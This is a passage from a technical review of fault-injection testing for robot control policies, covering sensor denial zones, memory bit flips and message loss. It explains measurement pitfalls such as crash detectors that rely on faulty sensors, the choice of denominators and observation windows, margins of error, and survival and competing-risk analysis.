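| Marquis and Farhood, stuck surfaces | Surfaces stuck at five deflections | Four deflections between the trained ones |
| Marquis and Farhood, flutter | Surfaces stuck at five deflections | Oscillation, and some larger deflections |
| *CAPABLE*, joints 0, 4, 5 and 6 locked | Locks on the same joints | Only the starting positions |
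| *CAPABLE*, joint 2 locked | Locks on joints 0, 4, 5 and 6 | The failed joint, also kept out of tuning |
| *CAPABLE*, six joints held out in turn | Locks on other joints | The failed joint, though joints 0, 4 and 5 had influenced the settings |
| *CAPABLE*, other faults on joint 2 | Locks on joints 0, 4, 5 and 6 | The failed joint and the type or timing of the fault |
| Jo and colleagues, friction | Locks on joints 0, 2, 4, 5 and 6 | The type of fault, and for joints 1 and 3 also the joint |

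## Lost cameras and range sensors in navigation and manipulation

Unlike a locked joint, some sensor faults affect a robot only in certain places. Sunlight through a window, for example, may blind a camera in one part of a room. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues, 2024) tests faults of this kind on a simulated robot that crosses a 10 by 10 metre maze to reach a goal. In each episode, the simulator puts a square zone at a random point in the maze. Inside the zone, either the camera image goes black or strong random noise distorts the readings from the lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, hits something or has taken 50 steps.

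### Success in the maze

The benchmark compares PPO with PPO-LSTM (PPO with memory), TD3 and DreamerV3. TD3 learns from stored experience and uses the lower of two estimates of each action's value. DreamerV3 learns a model of its surroundings, which includes a memory of past observations, and trains its policy on experience simulated with that model.

Policies with a camera had to find a pink sphere at the goal, which was always in the centre of the maze. Policies with lidar had a randomly placed goal but received its exact distance and direction, so lidar faults could hide obstacles but never the goal. The lidar tests covered only TD3 and PPO.

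The table gives average success over five rounds of 100 episodes. A dash marks a result published only as a point on a graph.

| Sensor and algorithm | Zones in training | No zone | 3 × 3 m zone | 7 × 7 m zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, TD3 | None | 87.2% | – | 51.4% |
| Lidar, PPO | None | 83.0% | – | 35.2% |
| Lidar, PPO | 3 × 3 m | 68.0% | – | 54.0% |
| Camera, DreamerV3 | None | 90.8% | 73.2% | – |
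| Camera, DreamerV3 | 3 × 3 m | 86.4% | 80.6% | – |
| Camera, TD3 | None | 88.8% | 68.4% | – |
| Camera, TD3 | 3 × 3 m | 82.4% | 73.2% | – |

Training with faults usually raised success under faults and lowered it without them. TD3 with lidar was an exception and did worse at every zone size after training with noise.

Memory alone did not make a policy tolerant of failures. DreamerV3 was the best camera policy, but after training with 3 × 3 zones, PPO-LSTM reached only 58.6% in them, compared with 69.2% for PPO without memory.

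### A crash detector that shares the faulty sensor

The maze comes from the navigation system in *Goal-Driven Autonomous Exploration Through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cimurs, Suh and Lee, 2021), which was not designed for tests with injected sensor failures. According to Wisniewski and colleagues, the original software detected collisions from the lidar readings. Adding noise to the lidar can therefore make the software report a collision when the robot has touched nothing.

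Such false crashes could easily dominate a sweep. Suppose the detector reports a crash when any of 20 readings falls below 0.3 metres. If every obstacle is 2 metres away and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre, each reading has a 4.5% chance of falling below the limit. The chance that at least one does is 60% at every step, so the detector would report a crash for nearly every robot soon after it entered the zone. If the lidar failed by reporting free space instead, the detector would miss real crashes.

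Wisniewski and colleagues replaced this detector with a signal that the simulator sends when two objects touch. They also removed a reward term that depended on the lidar's distance to the nearest wall, because they thought a policy should learn to avoid obstacles without it. Removing the term also kept the noise out of the return.

The general rule is to calculate every outcome from the simulator's true state, never from data that the fault can alter. This includes success, because software using a faulty position estimate can decide that the robot has arrived when it hasn't.

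The simulator's collision detector also needs checking, because it can miss collisions. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *ICSFuzz*, found this problem in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. In one case, the corner of a car hit the rear wheel of a bicycle and knocked it over, but the detector registered no contact for either vehicle. They found these cases by checking whether the true outlines of the two objects overlapped. Missed collisions were rare in ordinary testing, at under 0.03% of the collisions in one automated search. They would matter more in a sweep if a fault mainly caused light, glancing contacts of the kind that a detector misses.

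### Exposure depends on the route

A robot meets the fault only if its route enters the zone, so the size of the zone is not itself a fault probability. To see how much the route matters, suppose that the zone always lies wholly inside the maze and that a robot drives 5 metres in a straight line, parallel to a wall and midway between the two ends of the maze.

| Zone | Share of floor | Chance of meeting it, route through the centre | Chance of meeting it, route 0.5 m from a wall |
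|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 m | 9% | 43% | 7% |
| 5 × 5 m | 25% | 100% | 10% |
| 7 × 7 m | 49% | 100% | 17% |

A policy that keeps close to the walls would therefore look more fault-tolerant than one that crosses the middle, even if both fail whenever they lose a sensor. The zones are invisible and move between episodes, so a policy avoids them by luck or habit, though avoiding a bad area can be an advantage in other settings.

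Geometry may also explain part of the apparent threshold in fault tolerance in the camera results, where all four algorithms did much worse in 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 zones than in 3 × 3 zones. The goal for the camera policies was always in the centre. If zones lie wholly inside the maze, a 3 × 3 zone covers the centre in 18% of episodes and the two larger sizes always cover it. A policy that failed only when it could not see the goal up close would then lose 18% of its nominal success in 3 × 3 zones and all of it in larger ones. DreamerV3 lost 19% in 3 × 3 zones and TD3 lost 23%. This predicted jump would be smaller if zones could extend past the outer walls, since the three sizes would then cover the centre in 9%, 25% and 49% of episodes.

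Logging how many steps each robot spends in the zone helps separate exposure from tolerance. Another solution is to make the fault unavoidable. Wisniewski and colleagues did this for the camera policies by using a map with no obstacles and a zone that always surrounded the goal. PPO trained without faults reached the goal in all 100 episodes when there was no zone, but in only 5 with a 3 × 3 zone. Most robots entered the dark area and stopped.

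PPO trained with 3 × 3 zones succeeded in 75 of 100 episodes on the same map. Its robots drove in circles in the dark until they happened to reach the goal. This works only because the map has nothing to hit, so the result doesn't show that the policy can move safely without vision.

### More attempts and more crashes

The researchers also counted how each of 100 episodes ended for PPO with lidar, in the normal maze with obstacles.

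| Zones in training | Zone in test | Success | Crash | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| None | 7 × 7 m | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| 3 × 3 m | None | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| 3 × 3 m | 7 × 7 m | 49 | 51 | 0 |

For the policy trained without faults, the success count fell sharply in the zone because half of the robots stopped making progress. A reader who saw only the crash count might think the zone did almost no harm. *Cross-Modal Reinforcement Learning for Navigation with Degraded Depth Measurements* (2026) also separates collisions from timeouts.

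Training with faults nearly doubled success in the large zone and more than doubled crashes. Of the runs that ended before the time limit, 52% succeeded without this training and 49% with it. The most visible change is that the fault-trained robots kept going when their readings were unreliable. Their policy may also have become somewhat better at navigating through noise, since it finished the kind of runs in which the other policy stopped, and those were probably harder.

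The reward encouraged this. Reaching the goal earns 1, a collision costs 1, and every other step costs 1/50, so waiting until the time limit gives a return of −1. Suppose that a robot at the start of an episode can instead drive on without reliable readings for 20 steps, with probability s of reaching the goal and otherwise a crash. Its expected return is about

s − (1 − s) − 20/50 = 2s − 1.4

This is better than waiting whenever s is above 20%. If the collision penalty were 5 instead of 1, driving on would be better only when s is above about 73%. An experimenter who wants a policy to stop safely has to penalize crashes clearly more than timeouts during training. The policy trained without faults was probably cautious by accident, since its training included no such readings and gave it no incentive to stop for them.

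Suh and colleagues found a similar trade-off with robot arms when they replaced a faulty camera's input to the model with an average of normal images. With the scene camera blacked out, this raised one model's success from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the arm also displaced other objects in more episodes (13.3%, up from 6.7%). They suggest that the blackout had suppressed movement, while the replacement made the model act as if it had a valid image. Training the same model with blackouts of the scene camera avoided the trade-off when they tested it with that camera frozen. Success rose from 2.7% to 58.7%, and disturbance of other objects fell from 25.3% to 6.0%.

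### Black and frozen images after a grasp

The results of the main experiments by Suh and colleagues depend heavily on how a crash is defined. They tested GR00T and π0.5, the latter of which also appeared in the locked-joint tests. Both are vision-language-action models, like OpenVLA-OFT. They learned by imitation, so they are not standard reinforcement-learning agents, but the measurement problems are the same. Each model had two versions, one that received readings of the arm's own position and one that did not.

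The simulator blacked out or froze a camera shortly after the gripper closed. Each condition had 150 episodes (ten tasks with 15 starting positions each) and matched runs with normal images, which succeeded in at least 94% of episodes. The table gives the results for faults in the wrist camera. "Joint too fast" is the share of episodes in which a joint exceeded the manufacturer's speed limit at least once.

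| Model | Position readings | Wrist image | Success | Object dropped | Joint too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Yes | Black | 77.3% | 4.0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | Yes | Frozen | 69.3% | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| π0.5 | No | Black | 20.0% | 28.7% | 3.3% |
| π0.5 | No | Frozen | 42.7% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| GR00T | Yes | Black | 58.0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| GR00T | Yes | Frozen | 26.0% | 4.0% | 26.7% |
| GR00T | No | Black | 20.0% | 42.7% | 2.0% |
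| GR00T | No | Frozen | 9.3% | 6.7% | 58.7% |

For all four policies, black images led to more dropped objects than frozen images did, while frozen images led to more dangerously fast joint movements. Combining the two into one crash rate would hide this difference, so a report should define each unsafe event in advance and count it separately.

The evidence on drops is strong only for the two policies without position readings. For the two with position readings, the differences were 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points, and their confidence intervals reached or included zero. With the scene camera, the order was reversed for these two policies, and they dropped objects slightly more often when the image was frozen. Each policy also came from a single training run.

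For a fall to count as a drop, the arm must first hold the object more than 2 cm above its starting height for three steps, with both fingers touching it. The object must then lose contact with the fingers and fall more than 5 cm within a tenth of a second. A loss of contact doesn't count if the task is completed within the next 15 steps, since the arm may have released the object on purpose. This rule can still count a deliberate release in the wrong place as a drop, or miss a real fall that happens to complete the task.

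### Drops per episode and drops per grasp

A policy cannot drop an object that it never picked up. Its drop rate over all episodes is therefore a product of two rates:

drops per episode = share of episodes with a grasp × drops per episode with a grasp

A fault that makes a policy worse at grasping also gives it fewer chances to drop the object, so the drop rate per episode can fall while handling gets worse. Suppose one policy grasps the object in 140 of 150 episodes and drops it in 14, while another grasps it in 30 of 150 and drops it in 6. The second policy drops the object in 4% of episodes, compared with 9.3% for the first, but in 20% of the episodes where it grasps the object, compared with 10%.

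Suh and colleagues report both rates. The table shows those for the policies without position readings and a faulty wrist camera.

| Model and wrist image | Episodes with a grasp | Episodes with a drop | Drops per episode | Drops per grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, black | 130 of 150 | 43 | 28.7% | 33.1% |
| π0.5, frozen | 134 of 150 | 10 | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| GR00T, black | 142 of 150 | 64 | 42.7% | 45.1% |
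| GR00T, frozen | 145 of 150 | 10 | 6.7% | 6.9% |

The choice of denominator hardly matters here because the fault began after the gripper had closed, when most arms already held the object. It would matter much more for a fault present from the start of the episode. The fault could still start without a grasp, because the software triggered it once the fingers had been less than 2 cm apart for three steps, which also happens when the gripper closes on nothing.

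Drops per grasp can be misleading too. If a fault prevents grasps of awkward objects, only grasps of easy ones remain in the denominator, and the two conditions cover different situations. For this reason, Suh and colleagues use all episodes for their main comparison. Publishing the numbers of episodes, grasps and drops lets readers calculate either rate.

The same problem arises in navigation, where a stalled robot avoids collisions. Counting collisions per metre travelled would correct for this, although a robot that collides after moving only a short distance would then have a very high rate.

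### How long the observer watches

The length of the observation window can change a result even more than the choice of denominator. Suh and colleagues observed each run until the task was complete or the episode ended. They repeated the comparison using only the first 105 steps of each run, or only the first 50 steps after the fault began. The table shows the rate with black images minus the rate with frozen ones, in percentage points, for the policies without position readings.

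| Event and model | Whole run | First 105 steps | First 50 steps after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop, GR00T | +36.0 | +16.0 | +17.3 |
| Drop, π0.5 | +22.0 | +4.7 | +6.7 |
| Joint too fast, GR00T | −56.7 | −5.3 | −4.7 |
| Joint too fast, π0.5 | −27.3 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

For GR00T, the gap in drops was 36 points over the full run but 16 points counting only drops up to step 105, with the same policies and episodes. Longer runs in one condition don't explain the difference, since the median run lasted the full 220 steps with both kinds of image. The 16-point gap measures the early effect of the fault, and the 36-point gap measures its total effect over a long, mostly unsuccessful attempt.

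Short windows make frozen images look especially harmless. When the wrist image froze, the model's movement commands pointed in almost the same direction as in the clean run for the first 20 steps. By steps 50 to 79, the directions were nearly unrelated, and the dangerous joint speeds came even later.

In other comparisons, run lengths do differ. With black wrist images, the median run of π0.5 lasted 132 steps with position readings and 220 without them, because successful runs ended early. The worse policy therefore had about two thirds more time to drop something. Comparing runs over a fixed window after the fault is fairer, if the window is long enough for slow effects to appear. Methods based on time to failure can account for the unequal lengths directly.

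### Counting failed sensors

A sweep can raise the number of sensors that fail together, instead of changing how long or how often one sensor fails. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, did this in CARLA with zero to five failed sensors. The simulated car had to handle a stop sign, a right turn or a four-lane road. The faults were random noise, glare, unstable brightness and delayed images. At least one sensor always worked, and the policy received no warning of the fault.

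A count of failed sensors is closer to a severity than to a probability, because it describes how bad the situation is once it has occurred. To turn it into a forecast, an experimenter needs the chance of each count. If each of N sensors fails independently with probability p, exactly k of them fail with probability

P(k) = C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k sensors from N. Expected performance is the average of the results at each count, weighted by P(k). With six sensors, the weights look like this:

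| Chance that each sensor fails | None fail | One fails | Two fail | Three or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 5.7% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 53% | 35% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 12% | 30% | 32% | 26% |

A large difference at five failed sensors would hardly change the forecast unless p were high. But sensors often fail together, for example when they share a power supply or face the same low sun, and the formula then greatly underestimates the chance of many failures.

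The count also leaves out which sensors failed. In tests by Mahzarnia and Jamshidi with working lidar, a network modelled on a fly's brain succeeded in 73.4% of episodes without its left camera and 91.6% without its right one. MobileNet, a standard image network, succeeded in 85.4% without the left camera and 62.6% without the right. Which network scores higher with "one failed camera" therefore depends on which camera fails. Each network came from one training run, so the asymmetry may not be typical of its design.

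Losing a further sensor can even improve performance. On unfamiliar textures, another of their networks succeeded in 7.4% of episodes with lidar and 26.8% without it. In CARLA, several of the car's "sensors" are overhead maps with different amounts of detail, one of which shows everything the others do. A car left with only that map is much better off than one left with a single forward camera. A sweep over the number of failed sensors should therefore test every combination where possible, or draw combinations at random and report the worst result as well as the average.

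### Rejecting the sensor that surprises the model

Zollicoffer and colleagues used these tests to evaluate a way of ignoring faulty sensors. It relies on DreamerV3's world model, which predicts its next internal state from past events and then updates that prediction with the new observation. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the updated state q and the predicted state p:

surprise = Σ q × ln(q / p)

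where the sum runs over the possible states. Suppose that the model expects a clear road with 90% probability and an obstacle with 10%. An observation that changes these to 80% and 20% has a surprise of 0.04, while one that reverses them has a surprise of 1.76.

At every step, the method does the following:

1. It calculates the surprise from each sensor alone, with the others blanked out.
2. It ranks the sensors from most to least surprising.
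3. It starts with all of them and blanks them out one by one in that order, calculating the surprise each time.
4. It acts on the version with the lowest surprise.

For six sensors, this search takes about 12 calculations, compared with 63 for trying every combination, and it usually performed about as well as the full search. Training included randomly blanked sensors, because a missing input would otherwise be surprising in itself, but it did not include the kinds of corruption used in the test.

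As more sensors failed, the ordinary DreamerV3 agent's reward fell steeply, often to around zero or below. The reward of the agent that rejected surprising sensors fell only mildly in most tests. This agent also did better than one that trained with blanked sensors but could not choose which to ignore, which suggests that the selection itself helped.

These results measure reward, not crashes, so they do not show that the car drove more safely. Each point combines 15,000 steps rather than a fixed number of episodes. If episodes end at a crash, an agent that lasts 100 steps per episode contributes 150 episodes and one that lasts 500 contributes 30, so the averages for better agents come from fewer episodes.

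The researchers also adapted the idea to a car with one sensor, and varied the share of corrupted observations separately from the strength of the corruption. If the model reconstructs an observation unusually badly, the car ignores that observation and acts on its own prediction instead. Raising the share generally did more harm than raising the strength, although the two scales have no common unit.

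In the same setting, they compared two other ways of deciding what to reject. With 75% of observations corrupted, a classifier trained to recognise random noise earned an average reward of 572 under that noise, while the surprise measure earned 242. Under unstable brightness, which the classifier had not trained on, the classifier earned −466 and the surprise measure earned 72. The scores varied by hundreds of points, but they fit the expectation that a detector trained on one fault can fail badly on another.

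Surprise is also an imperfect sign of a fault. A working sensor can give a surprising reading, such as when a child runs into the road. A delayed image can look normal, yet delays lowered the reward of every agent in the tests with several sensors. A sweep of a method that relies on surprise should include sudden real events with all sensors working, and count how often the method rejects a correct reading.

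## Memory errors in navigation and the time before a crash

Faults can also occur in the computer that runs the policy. The computer stores the policy as numbers in memory, and a particle strike, a low supply voltage or a manufacturing defect can change some of their bits. The sensors and motors still work, but the robot no longer follows exactly the policy it learned.

*Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) reports an early sweep over memory errors in two simulated tasks. In the first, an agent has to reach a goal in a 10-by-10 grid while avoiding traps. In the second, a drone with a camera flies indoors, with no destination, until it hits something. The researchers injected some faults during training and others afterwards, but only those injected afterwards test a finished policy.

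### Flipped bits and stuck bits

| Fault | What happens to the bit | Decisions affected |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | It flips as the processor reads it | One |
| Lasting | It flips in memory | All later ones |
| Permanent | It sticks at 0 or at 1 | All |

The bit error rate is the share of bits that are faulty. One of the grid-world policies is a table with a value for each of four moves in each of 100 cells. At 8 bits per value, the table has 3,200 bits, so a bit error rate of 1% means 32 faulty bits.

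The same bit error rate can do very different amounts of damage depending on the type of fault. A flip always changes a bit, but a stuck bit matters only if it should have held the other value. In the grid world's other policy, a small neural network, 88% of the bits were 0. Sticking 1% of bits at 1 would change about 0.88% of them, while sticking 1% at 0 would change only 0.12%. A report should give both the share of bits the experimenter made faulty and the share that actually changed.

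The effect of a bit flip also depends on the bit's position. Wan and colleagues compared three 16-bit number formats for the drone's network. Flipping the highest bit of the whole-number part changes a weight by 8 in the format that gives that part 4 bits, and by 512 in the format that gives it 10. The format with 4 whole-number bits was consistently the most fault-tolerant.

### Why the axis is often logarithmic

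The drone sweep used bit error rates from 0.00001 to 0.1. A linear axis would squeeze every rate up to 0.01 into the first tenth of the plot, whereas a logarithmic axis gives each tenfold increase the same width. The grid-world tests covered only 0 to 0.01, so a linear axis was enough.

The range of realistic bit error rates is even wider. *FRL-FI* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2022) reports that conventional computers typically need a rate below 10^−15, while low-voltage memory and poor wireless links can exceed 10^−2.

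Sweeps for large networks also need to include very low error rates. *FortiSky* (Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of a similar drone network as 1.1 megabytes, or about 9 million bits. At a rate of 0.00001, that network would have about 90 wrong bits. The rate would have to be about 0.00000008 to leave half of the test networks undamaged.

A logarithmic axis can make a gradual decline look like a cliff. Suppose that success starts at 100% and halves with every additional 0.001 in the bit error rate:

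| Bit error rate | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 99% | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |

This curve falls smoothly on a linear axis, fastest at the start, but on a logarithmic axis it looks flat and then drops steeply. The apparent threshold is therefore not evidence that the policy suddenly breaks down at that rate. A logarithmic axis also has no zero, so the nominal result needs a separate mark.

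Other scales can be logarithmic in the error rate without being labeled that way. The *FortiSky* tests lowered the voltage of a drone's processor. Success fell gradually, from about 90% without errors to 80% at 0.76 times the chip's normal minimum voltage, but bit errors rise exponentially as the voltage falls, so each equal step down multiplies the error rate.

In these tests, bits that were wrong at a low error rate stayed wrong at every higher rate. Neighbouring levels therefore differed only by the added errors, which reduced chance variation between them.

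### Results after training

In the grid world, one-step faults had almost no effect on success compared with lasting ones. Wan and colleagues explain that the agent can make up for a single wrong move with later moves. Bits stuck at 0 and bits stuck at 1 did similar damage to the table, but in the network, bits stuck at 1 did much more damage than bits stuck at 0. The paper gives these success rates only as curves. The success-rate axis starts at about 70% for the table and about 25% for the network, which suggests that the network's worst results were much lower.

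For the drone, the researchers measured mean safe flight, the average distance it travelled before a collision, over 100 repeats per setting. Flipping bits in the network's weights shortened this distance in both test buildings, and higher error rates shortened it more. These results also appear only as curves.

The harm depended heavily on where the error occurred. Bit flips in the camera image did little harm because they affected only one frame, and neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Flips in the network's intermediate results did more harm, and flips in the weights did even more because the network uses each weight many times. Permanent faults in the intermediate results made the task impossible. The last layer was the most vulnerable because it directly determines the drone's action.

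As a simple safeguard, the researchers recorded the range of weights in each layer after training, added a 10% margin, and had the computer skip any calculation with a weight outside the widened range. This doubled success in the grid world and lengthened the drone's flights by 39%. The safeguard catches only large errors, but those cause most of the drop in performance.

The *FRL-FI* study extended the grid-world test to policies trained by several agents. Twelve agents learned in different mazes, and a server repeatedly averaged their policies into one. Under lasting bit flips injected after training, this shared policy succeeded more often than one trained by a single agent. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to the wider range of situations the shared policy was trained on. The agents did not help each other during these tests, so the result supports varied training but does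 not show that flying in a group is safer.

### Does 1,000 repeats give a 1% margin?

Both grid-world studies repeated each test 1,000 times and reported a margin of error within 1% at 95% confidence. For a success rate S measured over n independent repeats, the approximate margin is

1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/n)

| Success rate | Margin with 500 repeats | Margin with 1,000 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.4 points | 3.1 points |
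| 80% | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 2.6 points | 1.9 points |
| 99% | 0.9 points | 0.6 points |

With 1,000 repeats, the margin is 1 point or less only if success is above about 97% or below about 3%. At 50% success, a 1-point margin would take about 9,600 repeats. The claim therefore doesn't hold in the middle of the curve, where a reader looks for the shape of the decline. A drop in success from 52% to 49% between two levels could easily be chance, because with 1,000 repeats at each level the margin on the difference is about 4.4 points.

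The *FortiSky* paper reports a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points at 95% confidence from 500 flights. At its typical success rate of 90%, the correct 95% margin is about 2.6 percentage points. The reported figure matches one standard error, which corresponds to about 68% confidence.

The formula also assumes that the repeats are independent. If an agent always starts in the same cell and takes the move with the highest stored value, flipping the same bits will produce the same result, so each repeat needs a new random choice of bits to flip.

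### Survival curves and hazards

Mean safe flight is a time to failure measured in metres. It suits a drone without a destination, but an average gives little information about when crashes happen. A mean of 100 metres could come from flights that all end near 100 metres, or that end equally often at 10 and 190 metres. The average can also be imprecise. If a collision were equally likely at every metre flown, 100 flights would give a 95% margin of error of about 20% of the mean.

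A survival curve shows the timing. Its height S(t) is the probability that an episode has not crashed by step t, so it starts at 100% and can only fall. The hazard h(t) is the probability of a crash at step t for an episode that is still running at that point. An episode survives to step t if it avoids a crash at every step so far, which gives

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

If the hazard is the same at every step, this becomes the independent-damage curve from the tests with replaced actions.

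Measuring hazards could test Wan and colleagues' explanation for why one-step faults have only a mild effect. If later moves make up for a wrong one, the hazard should rise briefly after the fault and then return to normal, while a lasting fault should keep it high.

A falling hazard doesn't prove that a policy recovers, though. Suppose half of the random bit flips give a policy a 0.1% chance of crashing at each step, and the other half give it a 5% chance. Each policy's hazard stays constant, but the average falls from 2.6% at the first step to 0.13% by step 100, because nearly all the policies with the 5% chance have already crashed.

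### Two fault levels with a 250-step limit

Most tests stop at a time limit, so some episodes are censored, meaning they end before any crash. Leaving these episodes out of the average time to a crash can reverse a comparison. Suppose a robot has to keep its balance for 250 steps, and an experimenter runs ten episodes at each of two fault levels. At level A, six episodes crash, at steps 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120. At level B, two crash, at steps 20 and 40. The average over crashed episodes alone is 70 steps at level A and 30 at level B, so level B looks worse even though fewer of its episodes crash.

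| | Level A | Level B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that crash | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Mean time to failure among crashes | 70 steps | 30 steps |
| Mean time survived up to the limit | 142 steps | 206 steps |

The mean time to crash among episodes that crashed makes level B look worse than level A, although B has fewer crashes and its survival curve never falls below A's. B's mean is low because it excludes the episodes that never crashed, which would have raised it.

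The last row is the average over all episodes, using the step of the crash for each episode that crashed and 250 for each censored episode. For level A, the six crashes add up to 420 steps and the four censored episodes to 1,000, so the average is 1,420 / 10 = 142. For level B, the crashes add up to 60 steps and the censored episodes to 2,000, so the average is 2,060 / 10 = 206.

Statisticians call this measure the restricted mean survival time. It equals the area under the survival curve up to the limit. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) estimates survival times under a new policy from data collected under an old one. It uses the restricted mean to measure a policy's value and cites Uno and colleagues (2014) for the measure.

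The result depends on the limit. With a limit of 50 steps, both levels would score 46, because their crashes are identical up to that point. A report should state the limit and show the whole curve. Ten episodes per level are also too few for a reliable comparison, since a difference of six crashes to two could well be due to chance.

### Episodes that stop early

When every surviving episode reaches the limit, the survival curve is simply the share of episodes that have not crashed. The calculation is harder if some stop early for other reasons. Suppose that a software problem stops one of level A's four surviving episodes at step 50. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses that episode for as long as it ran:

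S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all crash times up to t

Here d is the number of crashes at a given step and n is the number of episodes still running just before it.

| Step | Still running | Crashes | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 40 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 60 | 7 | 1 | 69% |
| 80 | 6 | 1 | 57% |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 46% |
| 120 | 4 | 1 | 34% |

The number of episodes still running drops from 9 to 7 between steps 40 and 60 because one crashed and another stopped without crashing. At step 60, one of the remaining seven crashes, so survival is 80% × 6/7, or 69%. The mean, which is the area under the whole curve, is 133 steps. Treating the stopped episode as a crash would give 122, which is too low, and treating it as a full survivor would give 142.

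The estimate assumes that an episode's chance of stopping early is unrelated to how close the drone is to crashing. This is probably true of a power cut in the laboratory, but it may not be true of a rule that stops the drone when it leaves the mapped area, because a drone that has lost its way may also be about to crash. It is safer to count such exits as a separate kind of ending.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the method, which it credits to Kaplan and Meier (1958), to LLM agents. It records the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends the episode, and treats agents that reach the 20-step limit as censored. It reports survival curves and restricted means, and models how the hazard depends on the test conditions. A fault sweep could use the same model with fault level as a condition.

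### Reaching the goal is a competing ending

In navigation, an episode can also end because the robot reaches its goal. Statisticians call this a competing risk rather than censoring, because a robot that has arrived can no longer crash in that episode.

Suppose that two of ten episodes crash at step 40, six reach the goal at step 80, one crashes at step 120, and one runs to the limit. Three of the ten episodes, or 30%, end in a crash. If the experimenter treats the six arrivals as censored, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival is 80% × 1/2, or 40%, which gives a crash probability of 60%, twice the actual share. Censoring the arrivals amounts to assuming that those six robots would have kept driving and crashed as often as the two that were still on their way.

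A cumulative incidence curve avoids this mistake. It shows the probability that an episode has ended in a particular way by step t. At each step, the crash curve rises by

share of episodes not yet ended × chance that one of them crashes

At step 40, the curve for crashes rises by 100% × 2/10, or 20 points. At step 120, only 20% of the episodes are still running and half of them crash, which adds 10 points. The total is 30%, which matches the three crashes in ten episodes. The curve for arrivals reaches 60%, and the remaining 10% is the episode that timed out. *The Loss or the Architecture?* (2026), a study of methods for predicting competing risks, cites Aalen and Johansen (1978) for estimating these curves directly.

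A fault can raise the incidence of crashes without changing the hazard. Suppose a robot has a 0.2% chance of crashing at each step, with or without a fault, but the fault makes it take 200 steps to reach the goal instead of 100. The share of episodes that crash rises from 18% to 33%. The incidence curves show the full effect of the fault, and the unchanged hazard shows that the extra crashes come from the longer journey.

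The mean time survived also needs adjusting. A robot that always reached the goal at step 80 would score 80, while one that circled until the 250-step limit would score 250. Scoring each arrival as 250 fixes this, because only a crash then lowers the mean.

Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, makes a similar adjustment in tests of real robot arms without injected faults, using models of a type that usually learns by imitation. He timed successes instead of crashes, and gave an operation an infinite time if it ended in a way the robot could not recover from, such as losing an object outside the work area. He treated runs that were merely slow as censored. One model ranked third by restricted mean but first by its chance of beating a human's time. Rankings can differ like this when curves cross, and a single number is then not enough to decide which policy is better.

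Averages over successful episodes can mislead in the same way as averages over crashes. *DiffCVaR* (2026), a study of robot navigation, reports success, collision and timeout rates for all episodes but averages travel time over the successful ones only. In a fault sweep, averaging this way could make a harmful fault look helpful. If half of the routes take 50 steps and half take 150, the average travel time is 100 steps. A fault that makes every robot on a long route crash would cut that average to 50.

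### Counting time from the start of the fault

A fault can cause a crash only after it starts. If one fault begins at step 20 and another at step 200, and each robot crashes ten steps later, the times to crash are 30 and 210 steps from the start of the episode, but both are 10 steps from the onset of the fault. For errors that are in memory from the first step, such as those in the drone's weights, the two measurements are the same.

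The curve from onset includes only episodes still running when the fault begins. Later faults leave less time to observe, so a fault at step 200 of a 250-step episode allows at most 50 steps of observation. The Kaplan–Meier estimate can handle these unequal periods, provided the onset times are random or fixed in advance. The fault-free comparison needs pretend onset times drawn in the same way, as in the robot-hand tests.

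Sorting finished episodes by whether they had a fault gives a badly biased comparison, because longer episodes have more chances to receive a fault. Suppose that a harmless fault occurs on 1% of steps, that a robot has a 1% chance of crashing at each step regardless, and that there is no time limit. Episodes with at least one fault would last about 150 steps on average and those without any about 50, so the harmless fault would seem to triple the robot's survival time.

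To avoid this bias, an experimenter can compare all episodes at one fault level with all episodes at another, or count each episode as fault-free until its first fault and as faulty from then on. If faults recur, the experimenter can also log the number of steps since the latest fault to estimate how long the crash hazard stays high after each one.

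## Message loss, missing depth and the meaning of graceful degradation

Researchers often describe a policy's decline under faults as graceful, meaning that the loss is gradual and bounded. Unless they also state how much loss is acceptable, the term can fit almost any falling curve.

### Robots that lose each other's messages

In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, Koirala and Campbell (2026) tested four simulated robots that cross a shared space to reach separate goals. Each robot observes only its nearest neighbour and exchanges learned messages with the others. The robots' policies were trained to imitate an expert that could see every robot. During testing, the simulator cut off all messages for a set share of the steps in each episode, up to 95%.

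Koirala and Campbell report that 97% of robots reached their goals without a collision when every message was delivered. They also report that success falls smoothly as more messages are lost, which they call graceful degradation under moderate loss, but they publish the success rates under loss only as a plot. In their example episodes, all the robots arrive safely when messages are missing for 75% of the steps, but only one finishes when messages are missing for 95%.

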